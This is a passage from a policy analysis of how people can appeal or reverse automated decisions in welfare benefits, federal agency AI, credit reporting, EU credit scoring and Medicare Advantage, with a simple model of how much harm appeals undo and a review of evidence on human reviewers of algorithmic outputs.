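In all four cases, many people lost money or food before anyone independent reviewed the decision. A slow appeal does much less harm if the agency keeps paying until the appeal is decided. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the government must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments to people who depend on them to live. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits. It weighed the claimant's potential loss, the risk of a mistake and how much a hearing would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

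The error rate can change whether it is better to stop or continue payments during a review. Suppose software flags 10,000 people who each receive 200 euros a week, and a review takes four weeks. If 30% of the flags are wrong, stopping payments during the review withholds 2.4 million euros from 3,000 people who are entitled to it. Continuing them gives 5.6 million euros to 7,000 people who are not, though the agency may recover some of it. At the 85% error rate of MiDAS's automated findings, stopping payments would withhold 6.8 million euros from people entitled to it, while continuing them would overpay 1.2 million. Even at 30%, the smaller total does not clearly justify stopping payments, because losing 800 euros harms a family with no savings more than it harms a government.

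In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families after comparing its records with border data that seemed to show they had left the country for good. The border data were incomplete, and some of the parents had only been on holiday. After *The Guardian* and the Northern Irish news site The Detail reported the mistakes, HMRC said it would check employment records and give parents a chance to reply before stopping their payments. HMRC still compares the records and parents can't opt out, but taking these steps first should prevent many of the losses.

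### A short-lived federal right to opt out

The US federal government briefly required opt-outs for some of its own AI systems. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, introduced the requirement in a March 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). The requirement applied to "rights-impacting" AI, which includes systems that form a principal basis for decisions about access to government services.

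The memo required agencies, where practicable, to let people choose a human alternative through a convenient, prominent and accessible mechanism. This provided much of what meaningful refusal requires, since people would know about the opt-out and could use it without much difficulty. But the memo set no deadline for the human decision and did not expressly forbid agencies to treat a refusal as suspicious.

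The duty had three main exceptions:

- Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or in criminal investigations.
- An agency's chief AI officer could waive the duty if the human alternative would be less fair, for instance because it put a protected group at a disadvantage.
- The officer could also waive it if an opt-out would cause the agency undue hardship.

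The second exception addresses Huq's worry that human decisions can be worse. The first would have excluded a federal version of MiDAS, because its automated findings were about fraud. The memo still required agencies to notify anyone who suffered an adverse decision, including when AI had classified a transaction as fraudulent, and to offer human reconsideration where practicable.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. On 3 April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo requires agencies to give people affected by "high-impact" AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". It has no general opt-out, though people may get a choice about taking part in a pilot project, but only "when possible".

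*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the change as a move from opt-outs and active efforts against discrimination to remedies after the fact. *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the new memo also drops the duty to notify people who suffer an adverse decision. Other laws often require a notice when an agency refuses a benefit, but that notice need not mention AI, so a claimant may know she can appeal but not know to ask about the software.

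Much of the earlier policy survived. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) find the continuity between the two memos more striking than the differences. Friedler contributed to the first memo, which gives her some authority on this. Agencies must still test and monitor high-impact systems and stop using any that do not meet the minimum requirements, unless they obtain a waiver.

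Neither memo would have done much to help people like the victims of Robodebt or MiDAS. Both bind only federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance and decide most claims for food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. M-25-21 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a year's income by 26. A new Robodebt could therefore fall outside the memo however many people it harmed.

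### How many federal systems have an appeal process?

Federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of how they use AI. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and agencies classified 445 of them as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tracker built from OMB's data file, counts how agencies answered a question about whether people can appeal:

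| Answer on the appeal process | High-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Established | 16 |
| In progress | 78 |
| Not applicable | 34 |
| No answer | 317 |
| Total | 445 |

People may be able to appeal against more than 4% of high-impact systems, because a blank answer does not mean "no", as AI Analytics stresses. Many agencies did not have to answer the question. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) makes it compulsory only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed, and the 445 systems include some that agencies are still developing or testing, or have retired.

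The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 high-impact uses, almost half of all the high-impact uses reported. But only 138 of the VA's 367 total uses were deployed, according to the news site MeriTalk. At least 77 of its high-impact uses were therefore not deployed, and the VA did not have to give answers for them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had two more high-impact uses that were not yet deployed, so agencies had to give answers for at most 366 uses, and probably far fewer.

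Among the 128 uses with an answer, 12.5% had an established process, or 17% excluding those marked "not applicable". These percentages can't be applied to the other 317 uses, because agencies with an established process may have been more willing to answer.

Not all the blanks have an innocent explanation. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards, though that figure covers every compulsory question, not just the one about appeals. Some of the 78 processes "in progress" may now exist, since agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that date.

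Appeals make more sense for some systems on the list than for others. The VA's high-impact uses include a chatbot on its website, according to Air Force Times. A veteran who gets a bad answer from it needs correct information more than a hearing. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reported only nine high-impact uses. A researcher studying how well federal claimants can contest AI decisions would have to separate systems that help decide on payments from medical tools, chatbots and the 130 high-impact uses in law enforcement.

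Even if every agency completed the questionnaire, it would not show whether claimants can avoid or reverse automated decisions. OMB asks whether an appeal process exists, but not how many people use it, how long it takes or how often they win. It does not ask about opt-outs. Under OMB's question, Australia's tribunal would have counted as an established appeal process throughout Robodebt.

Agencies also have some control over which systems these questions apply to. A use is high-impact only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision or action. Agencies judged that 110 of the uses they listed did not meet this test, even though each belonged to a category OMB presumes to be high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler told FedScoop that it can be hard to say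 whether AI is a principal basis for a decision when a person also takes part, and that some agencies might use the wording as a loophole.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, agencies placed 175 in the new high-impact category and downgraded 32. For more than half of the downgraded uses, they said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. They upgraded eight other uses to high-impact.

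HHS, which oversees Medicare, Medicaid and several welfare programmes, classified just two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* describes one system not classified as high-impact that would read scholarship applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". A year earlier, HHS had treated it as needing extra safeguards. The system was not yet in use, and HHS may have good reasons for the change. But if a low first score keeps a reviewer from reading an essay closely, the applicant loses her chance at that stage, and M-25-21 would not require HHS to let her appeal.

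## Can borrowers avoid or correct a credit score?

Americans have had a legal right to dispute mistakes in their credit records since the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 now also requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. Colorado's new law gives people similar rights to reasons and correction, so lending can show how well such rights work after decades of use.

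### Why borrowers cannot opt out

Most US lenders look up an applicant's history at one or more of three credit bureaus: Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Banks, card companies and debt collectors report people's accounts to the bureaus. People cannot opt out of this (ProPublica, 2026). If a file contains a mistake, going to another lender rarely helps, because that lender will probably buy the same file. The files also affect whether someone can get certain jobs, rent an apartment or open a checking account, according to senators' letters quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers*.

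The closest thing to an opt-out is a credit freeze, which stops a bureau from giving someone's file to new lenders. It has been free since 2018 and is meant to block identity thieves. The bureau keeps collecting data during a freeze, and most lenders will not approve a loan until the applicant lifts it.

People with no credit file, or one too thin to score, have a similar problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises lenders and credit bureaus, estimated in 2025 that about 7 million American adults had no file in 2020. A file can also become thin by mistake. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the record of his mortgage had vanished after a decade of payments. Several lenders then refused to refinance his home or car because his credit history was too short.

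PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Points Lenders Toward Second-Chance Borrowers* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has urged lenders to look at cash flow, the money that moves through a bank account, when borrowers with criminal records have stronger finances than their credit files suggest. This would give applicants another route to credit, but they would have to hand over more data to use it.

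In *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing* (2023), Rachel Nam used loan applications to a large German online lender to study what happens to applicants who decline to share their bank data. Applicants who shared it were more likely to get a loan and paid lower interest. Riskier borrowers shared more readily, so this lender had little reason to treat a refusal as a bad sign, but other lenders might. He, Huang and Zhou (2023) showed in a mathematical model that when lenders draw conclusions from who declines, voluntary sharing can leave all borrowers worse off.

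### From refusal to correction

Suppose Ruth Adler had applied for her van loan in the United States, and the bureau still listed her old loan as open. The process would run like this:

1. **Notice.** The lender normally has 30 days to tell her it has refused her. It must give its main reasons or tell her how to get them. Under the federal rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) explains. If a credit report contributed, the lender must also name the bureau.
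2. **Free report.** Ruth has 60 days to ask that bureau for a free copy of her file.
3. **Dispute.** She tells the bureau that the loan is closed and sends proof. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to contact the company that supplied the information as well.
4. **Check.** The bureau forwards the dispute to her old lender, which checks its records and replies. The bureau usually has 30 days to finish, or 45 if she sends more information along the way.
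5. **Outcome.** The bureau must correct or delete an entry that is wrong or that it cannot verify. If the old lender confirms the entry, it stays. Ruth can then add a short statement to her file, complain to the CFPB or sue.

Even if everyone meets the deadlines, this can take two months. Ruth then has a corrected file but must reapply for the loan, because the law does not require the lender that refused her to reconsider.

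A borrower's rights also depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history. If the lender bought it from a company that compiles consumer reports, the lender must name the company, and the borrower can dispute the record there. If a landlord sent it directly, the lender has to describe the information only if the borrower asks in writing, and there is no bureau the borrower can ask to correct it.

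The weakest step in a dispute is the check, because the company that may have made the mistake checks the disputed entry against the same records that contain the mistake. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, told ProPublica that her score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The loan's account manager confirmed in writing that she was not responsible for it. All three bureaus still replied that they had verified the debt as hers, and when she tried again, TransUnion sent a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. She sued the bureaus in January 2026.

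Staffing may explain some of this. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 people responding to disputes that covered 38 million entries. If they had handled every entry themselves, they would have had about 32 seconds for each one. TransUnion says it has added staff since, but not how many.

### How many reports contain errors?

The best-known evidence on errors in credit reports comes from a study the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent to Congress in December 2012. Researchers recruited 1,001 people and reviewed their reports from all three bureaus with them. Anyone who found a potentially important error disputed it through the normal process. The researchers then compared each person's credit scores before and after any corrections.

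| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different score afterwards | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category, which could mean cheaper credit | 52 | 5% |

About four in five of those who disputed something got a change, and half got a different score. But the participants had an expert to help them find the errors, and Sheppard did not. The study also relied on the bureaus' own decisions to confirm errors, so it did not count false entries that lenders wrongly confirmed, and it could count true entries as errors if they were removed because a lender failed to reply.

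In a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded. Of these, 84 still believed their reports were wrong, and half of them planned to give up. The two studies measured errors in reports rather than wrongful refusals, so the 5% is not the share of rejected borrowers whom a correction would have helped. That share could be higher, because people with damaged files are more likely to be rejected.

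### Why did relief collapse in 2025?

More recent figures come from complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to the bureaus and records how they respond. A complaint ends in "relief" if the bureau reports that it acted on the complaint, usually by changing the file. In 2021, the bureaus reported relief in less than 2% of complaints, down from 25% in 2019, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2022). The CFPB criticised them publicly in 2022, and relief rose over the next few years. In 2025 it fell sharply again at two of the three bureaus.

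The table combines ProPublica's analysis of relief with figures from the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). About 90% of the people who complained said they had already disputed the problem with the bureaus, and the CFPB figures show how often the bureaus agreed that they had.

| Bureau | Relief | Agreed there was an earlier dispute, 2024 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
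| Equifax | No similar decline in 2025 | About 37% |
| Experian | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 | About 90% or more |
| TransUnion | About half its usual rate by October 2025 | About 30% |

ProPublica links the decline to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB, which began in February 2025. The bureaus blame credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. Credit reporting complaints to the CFPB rose from more than 150,000 in 2019 to more than 5 million in 2025. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that complaints of all kinds rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025.

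But a flood of bad complaints should have affected Equifax too, especially since the CFPB's form lets people complain about several companies at once. When one Texan complained about a fraudulent account, Equifax provided relief but Experian and TransUnion did not. Equifax also had a stronger reason to cooperate, because in January 2025, just before the change of administration, it agreed to pay $15 million and accept a binding order to improve how it handles disputes. The order did not specifically cover complaints sent through the CFPB, and one company is weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that enforcement affects how companies respond to complaints. The earlier recovery, which followed the CFPB's public criticism, also suggests this.

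The CFPB, under its new leadership, points out that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. This is compatible with ProPublica's findings, because the number of complaints closed with relief can rise while their share of all complaints falls. The CFPB also found that companies had defined "relief" differently. Some of Experian's decline could therefore be a change in labelling, although Experian did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about it.

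A relief rate is also not quite the same as a reversal rate, because nobody knows how many of the complaints were justified. The outcomes of disputes that people file directly with the bureaus would be more informative, but the bureaus do not publish them.

The CFPB now tells people to dispute errors with the credit bureau before complaining, and it may let credit bureaus send back complaints from people who have not. A borrower who says she filed a dispute could lose her chance of a second look if TransUnion has no record of it. Outsiders will also find it harder to spot such cases. In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing people's own accounts of their problems, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

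### What has happened to the duty to give reasons?

Federal rules include a sample form with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In two circulars, the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. In the second, the CFPB (2023) said lenders could not tick a box on the form if it did not describe the real reason. For example, if an algorithm marked someone down for her profession, "insufficient income" would probably not be acceptable.

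The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. That day it also withdrew its guidance on how thoroughly bureaus must investigate disputes and a circular on algorithmic hiring scores, which are the subject of the Eightfold lawsuit. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation require it. But a lender that just checks the closest reason on the form now has less reason to expect the CFPB to act.

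Enforcement has also shrunk. The CFPB dropped six credit reporting cases but continued one that accuses Experian of mishandling disputes, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). Experian denies the allegations.

### Errors that a dispute cannot fix

A dispute can establish whether an entry is true, but not whether the lender drew the right conclusion from it. Suppose Ruth's file correctly shows two late payments from a month she spent in hospital. She cannot have them removed, because she did pay late. But they are weak evidence of whether she would repay a loan now, and a model given only the payment dates cannot distinguish her from someone who ran out of money.

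| What went wrong | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | A closed loan listed as open | A dispute |
| Missing entry | Abdul-Bey's mortgage | A dispute, if the mortgage company supplies the record again |
| True but misleading entry | Late payments during a hospital stay | A reviewer who can take the explanation into account |
| Too little information | A short credit history | Other evidence, such as bank statements |
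| Unfair use of true data | A factor that stands in for race | A discrimination claim |

The first two are data errors and the other three are inference errors. Inference errors may be common. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less accurately for low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because their files contain less information. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals. A borrower who is denied a mortgage because her score is imprecise may have no false entries in her file to dispute.

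Discrimination law used to offer a way to challenge some inferences. Under disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a policy that looked neutral but harmed a protected group much more than others, unless it had a sufficient business reason. The plaintiff did not have to prove that the lender meant to discriminate, which is hard to prove with a scoring model. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending.

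The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Borrowers may still try disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, but they can no longer cite the regulation in support, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In October, two community organisations sued to overturn the change, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

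### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings

European courts have done more to open the scoring itself to scrutiny. In the case that led to the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The applicant asked how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the decisions.

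The EU's Court of Justice saw that this would leave a gap. The bureau knew how it had produced the score but could say it had decided nothing, while the bank had made the decision but might not know how the score was produced. The court therefore held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau then needs one of the article's three exceptions, and applicants can use their rights against the bureau as well as the lender. To use this ruling, Ruth would need to know how heavily her lender relies on the score, and the lender has that information.

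The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had used her data. The agency could, for instance, tell her how different data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula would not be enough.

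An agency also cannot refuse an explanation merely by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the customer may see. This protects real secrets from competitors without letting the agency judge its own claim.

In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the second ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, according to Rijo. SCHUFA announced a simpler score for 2026, with 12 published criteria, so that people can work out how they got their result. These changes make mistakes easier to find, but they do not let anyone opt out of SCHUFA's files or show how many refusals lenders later reversed.

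The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, adds a right to human review. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, even alongside human judgement, a consumer can have a person explain the assessment, hear her side and review the decision. She could tell the reviewer about a month in hospital, for example, without having to prove that any entry was false. But the directive covers only people who borrow for private purposes. Ruth wants the van for her business, so she would have to rely on Article 22 and show that the score largely decided her case.

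## How much harm do appeals undo?

A right to human review helps only the people who use it. Some of them lose appeals they should have won, and others win too late to recover everything. A simple model combines these limits:

share of wrongful harm removed = a × w × r

If wrongly refused people all lose the same amount, appeals undo a × w × r of the harm, where a is the share of those people who appeal, w is the share of appeals that succeed, and r is the share of the winners' loss that the reversal repairs. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 20% appeal, 70% of those win and the winners recover 80% of their loss, appeals undo 11.2% of the harm. Better reviewers could not raise this above 20%, even if every appeal succeeded and repaired the whole loss, because 800 people never appealed.

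### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Few organisations publish enough to fill in the model, but American health insurers have to report some of the figures. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. The latest results are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF.

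| Outcome in 2024 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Insurer refused all or part of the request | 4.1 million |
| Nobody appealed | about 3.63 million |
| Someone appealed (11.5% of refusals) | about 470,000 |
| Insurer reversed all or part of its refusal (80.7% of appeals) | about 380,000 |

Appeals undo 9.3% of the harm (the 11.5% appeal rate times the 80.7% success rate) if wrongly refused patients appeal and win as often as everyone else, and if winning repairs their whole loss. If winners lose a quarter of the benefit to delay, the share falls to 7%.

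Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the government's data on refusals do not separate those cases from the ones that staff decide alone. The 9.3% therefore covers both, and the figure for AI-reviewed cases could be higher or lower.

Wrongly refused patients may also appeal more often than others, since they have stronger cases. If they appealed at twice the average rate and won as often, appeals would remove 18.6% of the harm. At three times the average rate, appeals would remove 27.8%. The tripled rate is possible only if at most a third of refusals were wrongful, because otherwise these patients alone would have filed more appeals than the insurers reported in total.

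Nobody knows how many refusals were wrongful, and the answer makes an enormous difference. Suppose that every reversal corrected a real mistake. The 380,000 reversals then set a ceiling on the share of mistakes that appeals corrected:

| Share of refusals that were wrongful | Most that appeals could have corrected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% of wrongful refusals |
| 20% | 46% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 50% | 19% |
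| 80% | 12% |

We can't determine from the reversal rate which row is right, because an 80.7% success rate could mean that most of the insurers' refusals are wrong, or that patients and doctors appeal only when they are confident of winning. KFF adds that some of the original requests may have lacked documents. In those cases the insurer's first answer may have been reasonable, although the patient still had to wait.

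The plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, treat reversals on appeal as a measure of errors. They are suing over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that it has a 90% error rate, because patients win more than 90% of their appeals, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. Even if the plaintiffs are right about how many patients appeal and how many win, those results are poor evidence of how often the software is wrong about patients who don't appeal.

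An appeals process with a higher reversal rate can also reverse a smaller share of all refusals. In the traditional, government-run part of Medicare in 2022, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of refusals and won 63.9% of those appeals. Appeals therefore reversed about 5% of the ambulance refusals and 1% of the equipment refusals.

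### Who appeals?

Medicare patients have help that most affected people lack. A doctor can appeal for a patient, and if the insurer upholds its refusal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. A rejected job applicant usually has no professional to appeal for her and no automatic second review. The figure for other kinds of decision may therefore be lower than 11.5%.

Many people do not know they can appeal. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported KFF's view that Medicare Advantage patients may be unaware of the process or find it intimidating. In 2024, the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, published a survey of insured working-age adults. The most common reason they gave for not challenging a medical bill was not knowing they had the right to. This reason was especially common among young people and those on low incomes.

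The effort required can also deter people who have good cases. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied closures of local Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. After a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The people who gave up were therefore more likely than the average applicant to qualify. The study covered first applications, not appeals. If appeals work the same way, wrongly refused people might appeal less often than others, and the true figure for Medicare Advantage could be below 9.3%.

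Appeals can also widen existing inequalities. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) examined property tax appeals in Cook County, Illinois. It found that minority homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and likely to get a smaller reduction if they won, so all three terms of the model were lower for them.

Fear is a particular problem when the affected person still depends on the organisation, as an employee or a tenant does. More than half of the discrimination charges the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received in 2020 included an allegation of retaliation. These were only allegations, but a worker who has heard of such cases has a reason not to contest a bad score.

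Colorado's regulators have tried to remove some of these obstacles. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the department later revised, prohibited deployers from retaliating against people who used their rights. The draft also required them to deliver their explanations by two methods where possible and to accept requests at any hour. Under such rules, a deployer could still reject most appeals, but it would find it harder to discourage people from making them.

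AI may make appealing easier. Free tools that draft appeal letters to health insurers, such as Fight Health Insurance, appeared in 2024. The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed had already risen from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023. It did not rise further in 2024, but the tools were still very new.

If they do catch on, reviewers may become the bottleneck. In the earlier example of a company with 9,900 unsuccessful applicants, reviewing appeals from 5% of them took about 83 hours. If AI-written letters raised that share to 50%, the same ten-minute reviews would take 825 hours. A company that did not hire more reviewers would have to shorten each review or let people wait longer, so w or r could fall as a rises. Credit bureaus already blame mass-produced disputes for some of their delays and refusals.

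### Do human reviewers correct machines?

Many laws rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that research gave little reason to expect any of these to work, because people often follow bad advice from software and override good advice. He also thought such policies could do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting blame to the official who uses it.

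Green proposed requiring agencies to justify a system before they adopt it. They would need evidence that an algorithm suits the task and that staff can actually oversee it, and the public could review that evidence. This would shift the burden from individual reviewers to the institution, which can drop the system.

An experiment at the University of Washington supports his pessimism. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations from CVs of similar quality. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no race, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased advice even though they considered it poor or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations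 were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes.

Those participants were making first decisions and had no complaint to consider. Someone hearing an appeal knows that the applicant disputes the result and may have new evidence, so she should do better. But if she sees the original score and follows it nine times in ten, w is at most about 10%. If 11.5% of people appeal, the process would then remove at most about 1% of the harm.

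Experienced staff have done better in some real settings. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

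Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later studied four years of decisions by the same county's workers. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. The smaller gap shows that the workers were not just repeating the score, but it does not prove that their individual decisions were more accurate.

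The Washington participants had only short CVs to check the AI's advice against, whereas the Allegheny workers had separate information and knew the job. This is far from a controlled comparison, since the tasks and people differed in many other ways, but it suggests that a reviewer needs something to check the score against. Medicare Advantage has such a rule for appeals over medical necessity. A doctor with relevant expertise who did not make the original refusal must decide them.

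### What counts as a genuine review?

A company can claim human involvement by having someone click "approve", so regulators have written tests to rule out this kind of token involvement. The tests mostly concern people who take part in the original decision.

The EU data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines require human review to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. California's three-part test, as Zweifel-Keegan describes it, similarly requires the reviewer to understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and be able to change the decision.

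Colorado's test starts from a presumption against the deployer. The state adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, and Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, quotes the main provisions. If the software ranks or scores a person and the employer reviews the output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output influenced the result. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker:

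- independently analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise to reach her own view.

Evidence that the employer has decided against the software's output also counts.

Suppose a recruiter has an hour to review 200 applications, each with a score beside it. She is trained and can overrule the scores, and she looks at every CV for 18 seconds. Under the EU guidelines her review looks like a token gesture, because she cannot consider all the relevant data that quickly. In California her employer could argue that she meets all three parts of the test, although a regulator might doubt that 18 seconds is enough for analysis. In Colorado the employer would have to show that she had enough time, and it probably could not.

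In an example in the Colorado rules, the presumption applies even when a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The employer can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of that review, but it cannot if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

*Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues for the opposite starting point. It objects that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's and asks the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision. But a person can have that authority on paper and still defer to the tool. The Washington participants were completely free to ignore the AI, and many followed it anyway.

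Colorado's approach also has a weakness, because reviewers can spend time on decisions and disagree with the software without being accurate. A manager who overrode a tenth of the scores at random would often disagree with the software without correcting any particular kind of mistake. To estimate w, a regulator would need to know what happened in cases where the software was wrong, and none of these tests requires an employer to find out.

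Colorado gives people a separate right to human review after a refusal, and the adopted rules bar AI from assisting in it, according to Staney. This should reduce the risk that a reviewer repeats the machine's reasoning. But the Colorado General Assembly required this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so an employer with thousands of rejected applicants may argue that it cannot afford to review them all. In early December 2026, the rules were not yet final, and a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a challenge by the AI company xAI.

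### What can a late reversal repair?

The value of r depends on how fast the loss grows and how long it would have lasted without the appeal. Ruth Adler waited five weeks for her van loan and paid 600 euros in hire charges, or 120 euros a week. If she would otherwise have hired a van for a year, at a total cost of 6,240 euros, winning the appeal spared her about 90% of that. If she needed the van only for a ten-week contract, winning spared her half the cost.

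Some losses happen all at once. Once a landlord has rented the apartment to someone else, admitting that he should have accepted the first applicant doesn't repair her loss, so r may be zero even if she wins her appeal. Colorado's deadlines are long enough for this to happen often. A deployer has 30 days to explain an adverse decision and, under the adopted rules, 45 days to complete a human review, so an applicant who appeals as soon as she receives the explanation could still wait a total of 75 days.

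Medicare Advantage insurers have up to 30 days to decide an ordinary appeal about care that a patient has not yet received, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's health. Even if the insurer later pays the bill, the payment may not make up for a month without rehabilitation.

Suspending the decision during the appeal prevents much of this harm. A Medicare patient who appeals a hospital discharge in time can usually stay until the independent reviewer decides, without paying extra for those days. If her plan stops paying for a nursing facility, she can get a fast review, but if she loses, she has to pay for the days after coverage ended. A patient with little money may leave the facility to avoid that risk, even if she has a strong case.

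Social Security has a similar arrangement for people whose disability benefits it decides to stop on medical grounds. They can keep receiving payments while they appeal if they ask within about ten days of getting the notice, but they may have to repay the money if they lose. Suspension therefore raises r mainly for people who respond quickly and are willing to risk a debt.

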